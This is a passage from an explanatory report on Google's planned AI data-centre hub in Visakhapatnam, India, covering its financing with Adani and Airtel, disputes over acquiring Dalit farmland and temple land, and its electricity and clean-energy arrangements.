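Nxtra has since raised $1 billion from the investment firms Alpha Wave Global and Carlyle and from Airtel. At Adani's construction costs, $1 billion would pay for about 120 megawatts without borrowing, or nearly 500 if Nxtra borrowed three-quarters of the total cost. But Nxtra is also developing sites in Chennai, Mumbai and Kolkata, and Airtel has not said how much of the money is for Vizag.

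### Whether the partners' money is part of the $15 billion

The companies' statements leave unclear whether the $15 billion is Google's money alone or the cost of the whole project. Google calls it its largest investment in India, which suggests that the partners' money is additional. Adani Enterprises' October 2025 announcement describes the hub as an investment of about $15 billion, to be carried out with partners including AdaniConneX and Airtel, so the figure could cover everyone's spending. The same announcement promises "co-investment" by Google and Adani in power lines, clean energy and storage, but doesn't say whose money counts towards the total.

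The choice makes a large difference to how much Google itself would spend. The table below leaves out Airtel, which has not disclosed a figure. The last column compares Google's spending with the roughly $20.5 billion that computing hardware for a gigawatt site would cost at Epoch AI's prices.

| Reading | Google | Adani | Total | Hardware Google could buy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adani's $10 billion is on top | $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | 73% of the site |
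| Adani's $10 billion is inside | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | 24% of the site |
| Adani's earlier figure is inside | $10 billion | Up to $5 billion | $15 billion | 49% of the site |

The percentages are upper limits because Google must also pay for cables and energy, though its own chips may cost less than Epoch AI's prices imply.

Adani's $10 billion is probably separate from Google's $15 billion. If it were included, two-thirds of what Google calls its largest investment in India would be another company's money. Adding the two amounts also brings the project's total to $25 billion, which is much closer to the usual cost of a gigawatt of equipped data-centre capacity. Adani's plan to spend nearly the same amount as the state's $10 billion figure on the same capacity gives some support to the guess that the state's figure left out most of the computers.

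On either reading, Google will pay for the buildings through rent if it leases them. A 12% return on a gigawatt of construction would be about $1 billion a year, assuming Singh meant yearly income as a share of the building cost. Electricity and running costs would be extra. The first phase is due to open in 2028, so only two or three years of rent could fall within the pledge's period, and Google would presumably rent only part of the site at first. Most of the rent would come after 2030 and would not count towards the $15 billion.

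### What each side gains and risks

Renting would spare Google about $8 billion or more in construction costs while Alphabet is spending more than its businesses bring in. It would also let Google expand in steps. Having signed for 400 megawatts with AdaniConneX, Google could delay the rest if demand for AI fell short, though the contract may limit its ability to do so. But renting would probably cost Google more than owning over the life of the buildings, because Alphabet can almost certainly borrow for much less than the 12% AdaniConneX expects to earn.

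Singh thinks Adani won the contract because it can supply electricity, not because of its price, which he called broadly in line with the region. He said large technology companies in the United States have begun to build their own power supply, while Adani, as India's largest private utility, can provide it for them. Singh has an interest in promoting Adani, but his explanation is plausible because a data centre is useless without a grid connection.

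It also leaves Google dependent on one group for land, buildings and perhaps power. The state's order requires Raiden to propose a replacement if a partner leaves, but the replacement would need the site, and Adani companies hold the agreements for it. The 400 megawatts ordered are about seven times what AdaniConneX was running in early 2026. EdgeConneX's experience reduces the risk of such a large expansion, and Nxtra would reduce it further if it became a strong second builder. But Airtel's management said in May 2026 that its core business came first for capital, according to Outlook Business' *Airtel to set up 56 edge data centres within 2 years*.

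Google appeals to Adani as a very creditworthy customer that may attract others. "It's not just Google," Singh told reporters in Business Today's *Adani plans up to $5 bn investment in high-capacity data centres* (2025), saying many companies wanted to work with Adani at gigawatt scale. He had earlier called Google "one of the campus participants", so AdaniConneX may hope to bring other tenants to Vizag. Nxtra has a similar reason to want Google. A few months before the deal, Crisil Ratings' *Rating Rationale* had flagged that Nxtra needed to find customers in time for the large data centres it was planning.

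The danger for the builders is that Google may not renew its first contract. At 12% a year, AdaniConneX would need more than eight years to recover its construction costs, before paying any interest. A ten-year contract would leave little profit unless Google renewed or another tenant moved in, and buildings designed around one company's machines may not suit another's. If the debt ran for seven years, AdaniConneX would also have to repay it, or refinance it at the interest rates of the time, while Google's contract was still running.

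### Criticism of Adani's role

On 14 May 2026, sixteen days after the groundbreaking, Adani Enterprises signed a settlement with the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces US economic sanctions, and paid $275 million. The Indian ratings agency ICRA reported the settlement as a material event, while listing the company's long-term debt at AA- with a stable outlook. Such a settlement doesn't bar others from doing business with Adani, but it is awkward for Google, an American company that depends on Adani for land and buildings.

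Residents have opposed the data centre on social and environmental grounds, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data center projects backed by Amazon and Google, Adani opposed by residents*. Google replied that it had commissioned independent environmental audits and changed the design in response, such as using air cooling to protect local water.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also asked several companies about allegations that India's data-centre expansion was displacing Dalits, members of castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable. Meta and the Indian property group Hiranandani replied, but Google and Adani did not.

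## The three campuses and the land dispute

The allegations of displacement come mainly from Tarluvada, the largest of the hub's three campuses, where Andhra Pradesh acquired farmland from Dalit families for the data centre. At Adavivaram, inside Visakhapatnam's city limits, the dispute is over temple land. Rambilli, the third campus, has drawn fewer complaints about land.

### The three sites

Tarluvada is a farming village 34 kilometres from Visakhapatnam and about a kilometre from a national highway. The 2011 census counted 632 households and 2,586 people, with a literacy rate of 47%. In October 2025 the village had no hospital, cash machine, petrol pump or industry, according to The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes*.

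The campus is on and around a hill called Chukka Konda, where villagers grew cashews and mangoes. The Human Rights Forum, a campaign group in Andhra Pradesh, says that 90% of the site falls within a reserve forest, according to BehanBox's *Distributing Land Like Candy* (2026). Yet about two-thirds of the land the state first identified there was assigned to farmers or occupied by them. Both descriptions can be right if the official forest boundary includes land that the state had given out for farming. That would fit the account of Relli Ramakrishna, who farmed there and says in BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything* that her family received dense forest in the 1970s and took nearly a decade to clear it.

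Adavivaram and Mudasarlova are villages within the city corporation's area, and their shared campus is much closer to large numbers of people. BehanBox reports that the site is 120 metres from a drinking-water reservoir, which has a densely populated neighbourhood on its eastern side. A wildlife sanctuary is nearby. The campus land belongs to the Simhachalam temple, a major Hindu shrine.

Rambilli is in the neighbouring district of Anakapalli, near a naval base. The Federal cited reports that the site would need defence clearance and that the state would have to offer the temple other land in exchange for Mudasarlova. Work was therefore likely to start at Tarluvada.

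Under Raiden's plan, AdaniConneX builds at Tarluvada and Adavivaram, and Airtel's Nxtra builds at Rambilli. The state's approval spreads the data centre's 1 gigawatt of capacity across all three campuses, although South First's *Chief Minister Chandrababu Naidu lays foundation for $15 billion AI cloud hub* (2026) places all of it at Tarluvada.

### Why Google chose Visakhapatnam

Google needed a coastal site because its plan includes an undersea cable gateway. That ruled out Bengaluru and Hyderabad, where it already has research centres, but not Mumbai or Chennai. In *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026), AFP called the location ideal for India because of its cable links towards Singapore.

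Electricity was another condition. Smith told AFP that if a data centre would take power away from a community, Google either develops more supply or does not build, The New Indian Express reported. BehanBox lists the transmission lines around Visakhapatnam's steel plant and the city's reservoirs as advantages. Water is unlikely to have attracted Google, however, because the company's own assessment found pressure on the local watershed.

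The state government also worked hard to win the project. Its information technology minister, Nara Lokesh, credited "a year of intense discussions". Indian states compete for data centres by offering tax waivers, cheap power and fast approvals. Andhra Pradesh could also offer Google three large sites at once.

### How 480 acres became about 600

The state shortlisted 588 acres in October 2025, allotted 480 in December and had raised the total to 601.4 acres (about 2.4 square kilometres) by the groundbreaking in April 2026. Reports of 480 and 600 acres describe the same three campuses at different dates.

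| Campus | October 2025 shortlist | December 2025 order | By April 2026 | After 20 August 2026 | How Adani's companies hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 308 | 200 | 266.6 | 266.6 | Agreement to buy |
| Adavivaram–Mudasarlova | 120 | 120 | 160 | 165.8 | Lease |
| Rambilli | 160 | 160 | 174.8 | 159.8 | Agreement to buy |
| Total, acres | 588 | 480 | 601.4 | 592.2 | |

The Rambilli campus shrank by 15 acres after officials inspected the site. It is now almost exactly the size it was in December, so all the lasting growth has been at the other two campuses.

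The government order of 20 August 2026 eased borrowing and capped the Adani companies' liability. According to Deccan Chronicle, it also strengthened the guarantees on title, ownership and usability in the sale agreements for Tarluvada and Rambilli, and provided for sale deeds. Under Indian law a buyer becomes the owner of land only when the parties register a deed, so the Adani companies may not yet have owned either site in August. The newspaper's report on the order does not give a sale price, but the state's incentives for the project include a discount on the land.

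The state approved a lease of another 5.84 acres of city corporation land for Adavivaram. The yearly rent is 3% of the land's official registration value and rises by 5% every five years. That is about 1% a year, well below India's 4% inflation target, so the rent will probably lose value over time.

Gangarao, a local leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), had already accused the project of taking about seven acres of city land and fencing it with metal sheets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Data Centre Sparks Land Row As CPM Leader Alleges Illegal Allocation*. The new lease probably covers most of that land. If so, the project had occupied the land before the state gave it the right to do so.

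### Whose land Tarluvada was

The state divided the 308 acres it identified at Tarluvada into four categories, which The Federal lists:

| Category | Acres | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 110.6 | State land granted to poor families to farm |
| Encroached | 89 | State land that people occupied without a recognised title |
| Vacant | 102 | State land with no recorded occupier |
| Unclaimed | 7 | Land that nobody had claimed |

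None of the four categories is private farmland that owners can sell to anyone. The state had a legal claim to nearly all of the site before Google arrived, although families had farmed much of it for half a century.

The Wire and Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google’s India AI hub* (2026) both put the land belonging to Dalit families at about 200 acres, almost twice the assigned area. That figure probably includes the encroached land, since the assigned and encroached areas add up to 199.6 acres. Pyla Kondamma, a Dalit farmer and former head of the village council, also used the 200-acre figure when she told BehanBox that villagers had asked officials to take the vacant 100 acres and leave "our 200 acres alone".

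Ramakrishna said the government had granted two acres each to her family and 50 other landless Dalit families. That makes 102 acres, close to the official figure for assigned land. The number and caste of the households that farmed the encroached land are less clear.

### The law on taking back assigned land

Andhra Pradesh gave out the assigned land in the 1970s, as part of reforms that limited the size of large farms. A 1977 state law banned the families from transferring it. The ban protects poor farmers from richer buyers, but it also leaves them no lawful way to sell at the market price, so when the state wants the land, it is in effect the only buyer.

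Ramakrishna said a revenue official told her her family could use the land only while she lived, and that the government could reclaim it whenever necessary. Experts who spoke to BehanBox argued that taking such land for industry weakens the protection the 1977 law was meant to give.

India's main land acquisition law, passed in 2013, is stricter. It calls for a social impact study, the consent of 70–80% of affected families, and compensation of up to four times the market value in rural areas. But states can amend it, and Andhra Pradesh has exempted rural infrastructure and industrial corridors from the study and the consent rule. BehanBox argues that the law's checks don't apply at all when land passes through a state industrial agency's stock, as it did here. Researchers told BehanBox that they knew of no social impact study for any data centre planned or under construction in India.

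The state asked farmers at Tarluvada for their consent. More than 60% had signed when it began paying them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre*. The village head, B.R.B. Naidu, later said in Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada* that all but four or five were willing. He belongs to the chief minister's party, and his count does not show how freely people agreed.

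### What the families received

The government's rate for the land was Rs 17 lakh (1.7 million rupees) an acre, which it raised to Rs 20 lakh at the farmers' request. It then offered two and a half times that rate, Rs 50 lakh (about $57,000) an acre, according to *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests* in The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper. For people who farmed without a title, the government set a rate of Rs 10 lakh, half the Rs 20 lakh rate.

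The offer also included an outsourced job, a shop in a new complex, a small housing plot and 20 cents (0.2 acres) of land for each acre surrendered. Kondamma told BehanBox that the state deducted Rs 10 lakh an acre for the 20 cents, which reduced the cash to Rs 40 lakh. By that reckoning, families were buying land back at Rs 50 lakh an acre, the same price at which they had given it up. Another farmer, Chandala Sadamma, told AFP that she had received more than $82,000 for two acres, roughly in line with the lower cash figure.

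Kondamma said an acre earned about Rs 80,000 a year after expenses, so Rs 40 lakh equals fifty years of farm income. But she has to divide the money among a large family. A local developer also told The Federal that land prices around Tarluvada had doubled in many cases since the announcement, so a family that wanted to keep farming nearby could not expect to replace the land it had lost.

E.A.S. Sarma, a former head of India's power ministry who now campaigns against the project, told Arab News that the families were getting less than a fifth of the market value, but the article does not include his calculation. The village head said brokers had offered Rs 1.15 crore (11.5 million rupees) an acre, a little over twice the state's price. The government's base rate of Rs 20 lakh (2 million rupees) is less than a fifth of that offer, so Sarma may have used the base rate instead of the full payment.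 The brokers' offer is weak evidence of market value, because a local legislator said middlemen were misleading farmers with false promises.

Paying more for the land would hardly have changed the cost of the project. At Rs 50 lakh an acre, all the assigned land at Tarluvada costs about Rs 55 crore ($6.3 million). At the brokers' price, it would have cost about $14.5 million, or about a thousandth of Google's pledge.

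### Complaints of pressure and unequal treatment

The most detailed complaints come from BehanBox's interviews with Kondamma and Ramakrishna. Both said officials arrived in mid-2025 and offered to correct old errors in the land records, something villagers had been requesting for decades. The families agreed to a survey and only afterwards learned that a company wanted the land. Ramakrishna said officials warned them that if they refused, they would lose both the land and the compensation. Fifteen of the 50 families gave in early, and the rest followed.

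The survey also reduced what some families could claim. Kondamma said her family had farmed two acres, but its title document listed 1.8 and the new records only 1.6. At Rs 40 lakh an acre, the missing 0.4 acres would have been worth Rs 16 lakh. Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and had received payment for two. Kondamma said the families were still waiting for the jobs, shops and replacement plots almost eight months after handing over the land. Both oppose the project, but their figures for the price and area closely match those in other reports, which makes the rest of their accounts more credible.

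Kondamma also told The Wire that the state was taking only Dalit land and leaving dominant castes' land alone. The Tarluvada land list partly supports her claim, since it includes no ordinary private holdings. The state may have chosen the site without regard to caste, because it already had a claim to the land. Even so, the loss falls heavily on Dalits, because they were the main holders of the assigned land and few of them have other land. In Visakhapatnam district, 68% of Dalit households own no land.

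Some villagers welcomed the project. Bali Venkatrao, a former deputy village head who gave up about four acres of assigned land, told The Federal he was happy that Google was coming. Another farmer, who had surrendered 11 acres, expected his income to double and asked only that villagers get the first jobs. The Business Standard, citing the magazine Frontline, reported that the Dalit community was divided.

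The state blames outsiders for part of the opposition. Ganta Srinivasa Rao, the area's legislator, said that a proxy for an influential official had filed a court case in farmers' names without telling them. Chief minister Naidu ordered action against such people and said one of the named farmers was dead. He also said that this was the only project for which the state had raised its announced compensation. The allegation has some support, because farmers also complained about cases that others had filed in their names. But it does not explain why Ramakrishna was still waiting for half her money.

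The government told AFP it was building new homes for people who had lived on the site. Kondamma and Ramakrishna lost fields, and Kondamma wanted farmland in return.

Google's Smith told AFP that the hub was a "multi-decade commitment" and that communities around it "must be better off for our being here". In the published remarks, he did not address the price of the land or the claims of pressure. Google never dealt with the families as a buyer because the state acquired the land and sold it to Adani's companies, but a Google subsidiary applied for the project and asked for the sites.

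Details of the land dispute are difficult to check independently. The Human Rights Forum demanded a halt to land acquisition on 18 October 2025, four days after Google's announcement, according to The Siasat Daily's *Activists raise alarm over ‘Google-Adani’ data center in AP*. It later used India's freedom-of-information law to ask how the land had moved between departments. V.S. Krishna, the group's coordinator in Visakhapatnam, told BehanBox that officials refused, citing third-party confidentiality. A video of Tarluvada women refusing to give up their land spread widely until Meta restricted it, citing orders under India's Information Technology Act.

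### The temple's better terms

The state industrial agency allotted the temple's 160 acres at Adavivaram to the project in April 2026 and leased them to an Adani company, according to The News Minute's *Google-Adani data centre*. The state did not buy the land from the temple. Satellite images obtained by BehanBox indicate that clearing had begun in February, two months before the allotment.

A petitioner in the Andhra Pradesh High Court argues that the temple cannot part with the land without the court's permission. The state replied that the temple had only leased the land to the industrial agency, for about Rs 26 crore a year, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances*.

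That is about Rs 16 lakh an acre every year. In roughly three years the temple will earn as much per acre as a Tarluvada family received for giving up its land permanently, and the temple will still own the site. City land is worth more than village land, which explains some of the gap. But a lease would have given the Tarluvada families the lasting income that Kondamma said they needed to replace their crops.

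### Google's other sites in India

Google already serves Indian customers from two cloud regions, its name for groups of data centres in one area. It opened the Mumbai region in 2017 and the Delhi region in 2021. Raiden also rents data-centre space from the Adani Group in Noida, near Delhi, under a 2022 lease, so Google was already Adani's tenant before the Visakhapatnam deal. In August 2025 Google and Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, announced a cloud region at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, to serve Reliance's businesses.

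The $15 billion almost certainly doesn't cover any of these sites. Google has tied the sum to the Visakhapatnam hub for the years 2026 to 2030. The Mumbai and Delhi regions were running long before 2026, and Google announced Jamnagar as a separate project with a different partner.

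## Electricity supply and clean energy

All three campuses will need new high-voltage connections before Google can run a full set of servers there. The state and Adani both put the hub at about 1 gigawatt, a figure The New Indian Express repeated in *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). Google has not confirmed the figure.

### How much electricity the hub will use

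At a constant 1 gigawatt, the hub would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Actual use will probably be lower, at least at first, because demand on servers varies during the day and Google plans to fill the site in phases.

Andhra Pradesh uses roughly 80 billion kWh of electricity a year, an estimate based on the state's peak demand of 14,610 megawatts in 2024–25. *Andhra Pradesh’s Power Demand to Double in a Decade*, in The Hans India, gives that peak figure, citing India's national power planner, the Central Electricity Authority. The estimate assumes that average demand is 60–65% of the peak, a plausible ratio for a large Indian state.

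| Average load at the hub | Use per year | Compared with the state's present consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 5.3 billion kWh | 7% |
| 800 MW | 7.0 billion kWh | 9% |
| 1,000 MW | 8.76 billion kWh | 11% |
| 2,091 MW | 18.3 billion kWh | 23% |

Even 11% is a lot for one customer, but the state should be able to absorb it. The Central Electricity Authority expects the state's peak demand to grow by nearly 7% a year, or about 1,000 megawatts in the first year. A full hub would add roughly as much demand as one year of that growth.

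The 2,091-megawatt figure in the table comes from government filings attached to Raiden's proposal. Outlook Business gives the split as 465 megawatts for Adavivaram, 929 for Tarluvada and 697 for Rambilli. The ratio is almost exactly 2:4:3, so Raiden may have planned nine identical blocks of about 232 megawatts each.

The request for twice the advertised capacity matters mainly for the size of the power lines. The advertised 1 gigawatt is the better guide to how much electricity power stations must generate. Large data centres often have duplicate connections in case one fails, and Raiden may also have reserved room to expand. Air cooling can need extra power too, though hardly enough to double the total. The state's planners also allow a wide margin, expecting data centres with 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment to need nearly 15 gigawatts of supply.

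### From the power station to the server

Electricity for the hub will travel most of the way at very high voltage. A transformer at the power station raises the voltage, which lowers the current needed to carry the same power, so the wires lose less energy as heat. India's main long-distance lines run at 400 or 765 kilovolts (kV). Substations near the city reduce that to 220 kV or less, and equipment on the campus reduces it again for the servers.

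If the grid fails, batteries inside a data centre take over within a fraction of a second, but they usually last only long enough for backup generators to start. Reji Kumaar Pillai, who heads the India Smart Grid Forum, a think tank set up by the government and industry, writes in *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses* (2026) that AI training requires power 99.9% of the time and inference 99.999%. The first standard allows almost nine hours without power a year, and the second about five minutes. Most of the uses Google has named for Vizag are inference or ordinary web services, so the hub will need something close to the stricter standard.

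Pillai recommends batteries that hold at least 200 megawatt-hours. At a load of 1 gigawatt, 200 megawatt-hours would last 12 minutes. He also recommends dedicated power lines with enough spare capacity to survive two failures.

A data centre can also destabilise the grid that supplies it. During AI training, thousands of chips start and stop together. Pillai gives the example of a site whose load drops from 500 to 100 megawatts within seconds or minutes. He says present grids cannot handle swings of more than 20% in seconds. The Vizag site's load should vary less if the site mostly answers users' requests.

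Sudden disconnection may be the bigger danger there. In July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect, removing 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Grid officials had to cut power plant output to avoid a blackout, according to Outlook Business' *Will AI and Cloud Growth Push India's Data Centres to the Edge*. Pillai wants India to require large data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage. He says India's current rules were not designed for single loads above 200–300 megawatts. All three Vizag campuses exceed that range, according to Raiden's filings.

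### The lines and substations

The largest planned addition to the local grid is a 765/400 kV substation at Pendurthi, on the edge of Visakhapatnam. India's National Committee on Transmission recommended it on 12 August 2025, two months before Google announced the hub. Its main purpose is to supply renewable electricity to factories that will make hydrogen and ammonia. It will also serve data centres around Pendurthi, according to the trade article *Interstate transmission scheme proposed for green hydrogen plants in Vizag* (Pillai, 2025).

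A 765 kV line of about 200 kilometres will join Pendurthi to Srikakulam, up the coast, and another of about 350 kilometres will run inland to a new substation called Khammam-II. A third link, of about 20 kilometres, will connect Pendurthi to an existing 400 kV line owned by the state's transmission company, APTRANSCO. Planners added this link because data centres need a reliable supply.

Adani Energy Solutions, another company in the Adani Group, won the contract in July 2026 through competitive bidding. Prokerala's *Adani Energy Solutions wins Rs 8,500 crore transmission project* (2026), an IANS story, reports that the company has 30 months to deliver. If that period began with the award, the work would finish around January 2029, five months after Naidu's date for opening the hub's first phase. The first phase may therefore have to run on the existing network and whatever the state adds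 to it before the opening.

The contract gives the Adani Group another role in the supply chain. The India Forum (2026) calls it odd that most foreign data-centre investors in India have partnered with relative newcomers to the business, such as Adani, rather than established operators. Adani's experience in electricity is a likely reason for Google's choice, as Singh told investors.

The Pendurthi substation will have little capacity for data centres if all the hydrogen plants go ahead. Its four transformers will have a combined rating of 6,000 megavolt-amperes, or very roughly 6,000 megawatts. Estimates of hydrogen and ammonia demand range from 4,500 to 5,000 megawatts, which would leave 1,000–1,500 megawatts for everything else, or nothing if one transformer were out of service. The plan in the Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the 41st Meeting of National Committee on Transmission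 (NCT)* (2026) includes space for two more transformers, which would raise the rating to 9,000 megavolt-amperes.

The hydrogen plants may also never be built. The same minutes record that a similar transmission scheme at Kandla, in Gujarat, had stalled because no hydrogen developer had applied for a connection. The Vizag scheme is more secure because the state-controlled company NTPC Green Energy had asked for 2,500 megawatts there from September 2028. Any hydrogen project that drops out would free capacity for data centres.

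The state is responsible for most of the shorter connections:

| Work | Who builds it | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendurthi substation and interstate lines | Adani Energy Solutions | Rs 8,500 crore | 30 months from July 2026 |
| 400/220 kV substation and power corridors at Rambilli | Andhra Pradesh government | No figure found | Part of a network planned for 2034 |
| Similar works for Tarluvada and Mudasarlova | Andhra Pradesh government, proposed | No figure found | Part of the same plan |
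| 55 projects across the state, including a substation near Rambilli | APTRANSCO | Rs 9,319 crore for all 55 | No date found |

The works for Google's campuses are part of a plan that the state presented in June 2026 (Ilyas, *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand*, 2026). The 55 projects come from an earlier programme (Power Peak Digest, *APTRANSCO plans Rs 9300 crore transmission expansion in Andhra Pradesh*, 2026).

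The June plan covers 16 data-centre projects, including Google's. Together they would need nearly 15 gigawatts by the financial year 2036–37, slightly more than the state's peak demand in 2024–25. The Central Electricity Authority forecasts that the peak will rise by 14,240 megawatts to 28,850 megawatts by 2034–35, and attributes the growth to industry, ports, irrigation and cities. If the forecast largely leaves out the new data centres, the state would have to supply close to 15 gigawatts on top of the forecast peak.

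K. Vijayanand, the state's top energy official, calls the approach "Infrastructure First" (Srikanth, 2026, *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag*). The state will expand its network before demand has fully appeared. This is sensible for Google's first phase, since power lines can take longer to build than data centres, but riskier for projects that are still only proposals.

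### Google's own distribution licence

Raiden first planned to buy power from the local distribution companies. In April 2026 the state cabinet approved an arrangement that would in effect make Google the electricity distributor for its own site. According to Power Peak Digest (2026), a distribution licence would let Google buy directly from generators, and electricity accounts for 40–60% of a data centre's operating costs.

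The licence would restrict Google to supplying data-centre operations inside the licensed area. Angel One's *Andhra Pradesh Grants Google 1st of its Kind Discom License* reports that Google could get electricity from renewable producers, long-term contracts, its own power plants or the power exchanges, where companies trade it at short notice. Google would need permission from the state's electricity regulator to sell to anyone outside the area.

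The cabinet's approval may not have been the last step. The Core, a business news site, explains that state regulators grant electricity distribution licences under India's Electricity Act of 2003. Power Peak Digest and Energetica India's *Google Secures Discom Licence for 1 GW Vizag Data Centre Hub* (2026) both report a decision by the cabinet, not the regulator.

A licence would make it easier for Google to buy clean power, but equally easy to buy coal power. The hub's notified partners include a company belonging to Adani Power, whose stations mostly burn coal. Neither Google nor Adani has explained what that company will do.

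### What Google has promised and what it has signed

Google's promise to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres require is the firmer of its two energy promises. But in December The New Indian Express described the commitment more narrowly, as covering "dedicated transmission infrastructure for the AI hub". The hub can also require upgrades that are not dedicated to it, as at Pendurthi.

Google has not given a figure for its clean energy commitment. At the groundbreaking in April 2026, Google Cloud described a strategy that "prioritizes bringing new clean energy supply to the electricity grid". Six months later, Google's Alexander Smith said the company was still "planning to invest" in new projects, according to The New Indian Express. Google's announcements do not include the $2 billion for renewable energy that was part of the earlier $6 billion plan.

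By early December 2026 Google had not announced a signed power contract for the hub, so there is no seller, technology, capacity or start date to report. A private contract may exist, but Google tends to publicise the contracts it signs elsewhere. Google says it has contracted for more than 6,200 megawatts of new generation and capacity in Texas, and it names the developers, including AES, ENGIE and Ørsted. One of its new data centres there will stand beside a solar and battery plant.

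Smith also said the new projects would go "above and beyond what regulations require". That pledge became harder to meet in September 2026, when Andhra Pradesh announced that data centres must use 70% renewable energy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Sets 70% Renewable Energy Rule for Data Centres, Addresses Water Concerns* (2026). For a hub using 8.76 billion kWh a year, 70% is about 6.1 billion kWh. Generating that much would take about 2.8 gigawatts of solar panels producing an average of a quarter of their maximum output. Only clean energy beyond that amount would clearly exceed the requirement.

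The state has plenty of places to build solar and wind farms. The Central Electricity Authority (2025) recorded 51 gigawatts of renewable potential in three areas, Kurnool, Ananthapuram and Kadapa. But all three are in the inland south-west, hundreds of kilometres from Visakhapatnam, and need new transmission lines. The committee recommended the first of these lines in August 2025. Developers would have 30 months to build them after taking over each project, so they could not be ready before 2028.

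### Matching over a year and matching every hour

A company that says it "matches" its electricity use with clean energy may mean annual or hourly matching. Under annual matching, it buys at least as much power from solar, wind or other clean sources as it uses over the year, so surplus solar power at noon can offset coal power at midnight. Hourly matching requires enough clean power in each hour to cover that hour's use.

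If Google bought the output of 4 gigawatts of solar panels in Andhra Pradesh, and the panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output, they would generate 8.76 billion kWh a year. The hub would use the same amount running at a constant 1 gigawatt, so Google could claim to match 100% of the hub's annual use. But if the panels covered the hub's needs for ten hours a day, they would match about 42% of its use hour by hour, and other power stations would supply the hub for the remaining 14 hours.

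To cover those 14 hours with stored solar power, Google would need batteries holding at least 14 gigawatt-hours, 70 times the minimum that Reji Kumaar Pillai recommends for backup. Wind farms would reduce the storage needed, because they also generate at night. Energy experts quoted in The Core's *AI Hyperscalers Will Change India’s Power Demand And Renewables Aren’t Enough* (2026) argued that India's AI data centres will need gas and other sources as well as renewables.

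Annual matching would not make the hub run on clean power at night, but it still does some good. At midday, the same solar farm would send up to 3 gigawatts to other customers, and much of that would replace coal-fired power.

Google has promised neither kind of matching for Vizag. In 2020 it set a goal of using carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. In its announcements about the hub, Google does not apply that goal to the site and promises only that new clean supply will reach the grid, a promise it could keep with a single small solar farm.

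### The Energy Impact Program

On 1 December 2026 Google announced three years of funding for an Energy Impact Program in Andhra Pradesh. It will pay for batteries with the Eastern Power Distribution Company of Andhra Pradesh, the public utility that serves Visakhapatnam, and a local research centre for energy transition. It will also support courses in running solar and battery equipment, and work with local partners on clean-energy schemes to lower electricity bills.

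Batteries on the distribution network can charge when solar power is plentiful, discharge in the evening when demand is high, and relieve overloaded local lines. They would help the utility's other customers but supply little of the hub's own electricity. A 100 megawatt-hour battery, for example, would run the hub for six minutes.

Google has not published the programme's budget or the size of the batteries. A similarly named fund in Texas has $30 million, equal to 0.2% of the Vizag pledge. The programme is therefore likely to add only modestly to the promised power projects, and it cannot replace them.

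### The objection about coal

Critics say that data centres will add demand to grids that still rely heavily on fossil fuels. Coal still generates most of India's electricity. Non-fossil sources made up 54.5% of the country's 539 gigawatts of generating capacity in June 2026, but a solar farm produces much less electricity over a year than a coal plant of the same capacity.

If the hub drew 1 gigawatt from the Indian grid all year, it would cause about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, at the grid average of roughly 0.7 kilograms per kWh. Meeting 70% of its use with additional renewable energy would cut that to about 1.8 million tonnes, by annual accounting. The renewable energy must be additional because if Google bought power from solar farms that would have been built anyway, other customers would have to use more coal.

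Google responds that its clean-energy investments will help India reach 500 gigawatts of non-fossil capacity by 2030. India had about 294 gigawatts in June 2026, so it needs roughly 206 more. The 4 gigawatts of solar in the example above would supply about 2% of that, which would offset the hub's own use over a year but would not noticeably speed up the national programme. For now, the critics have the stronger argument, because the hub is under construction and Google has named no new power plant to supply it.

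### Who pays for the grid

The other objection is that ordinary customers will pay for lines built for technology companies. Google's promise should prevent this for any line that serves only its campuses. The cost of shared lines is harder to assign. Adani Energy Solutions will build the Pendurthi scheme with its own and borrowed money, then recover the cost through yearly charges on users of the grid.

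The effect on bills depends on how many people share those charges. Annual charges equal to 12% of the construction cost, an illustrative rate, would be about Rs 1,020 crore. Spread over all the electricity used in Andhra Pradesh, they would add about 13 paise (Rs 0.13) per kWh, or Rs 13 a month for a household using 100 kWh. Spread over the whole country, they would add less than 1 paisa per kWh. India shares much of the cost of interstate lines among users in many states, so the true effect should be nearer the lower figure. Hydrogen plants account for most of the planned demand.

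If Andhra Pradesh builds its own network to serve 15 gigawatts of data centres and only half of them open, local customers could pay more to cover the unused lines and substations. Google has offered to fund what its hub requires, but that would not cover equipment built for companies that never came.

A large customer can also lower other customers' bills. Lines and substations cost much the same however much power they carry, so a data centre that runs day and night and pays its full share leaves less for others to pay. Google's distribution licence may weaken that benefit, because the local utility would no longer sell it electricity. The discount of Rs 1 per unit that the state has offered the project also weakens the benefit.

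The price of electricity could matter more than the cost of the lines. Demand in India is hard to meet after sunset, when solar output disappears. Google's licence would let it buy on the power exchanges, and an extra gigawatt of demand on a summer evening could push up the price that Andhra Pradesh's utilities pay there. Google needs to secure enough evening supply by the time the first phase opens in 2028 to keep its assurance that it will not take power away from a community.

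## Cooling, water, wildlife and the court cases

How much water the campuses need will depend on how Google cools the servers, and Visakhapatnam already rations its water. The city gets 410 million litres a day and needs 480 million, according to government figures in *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

### Two ways to shed heat

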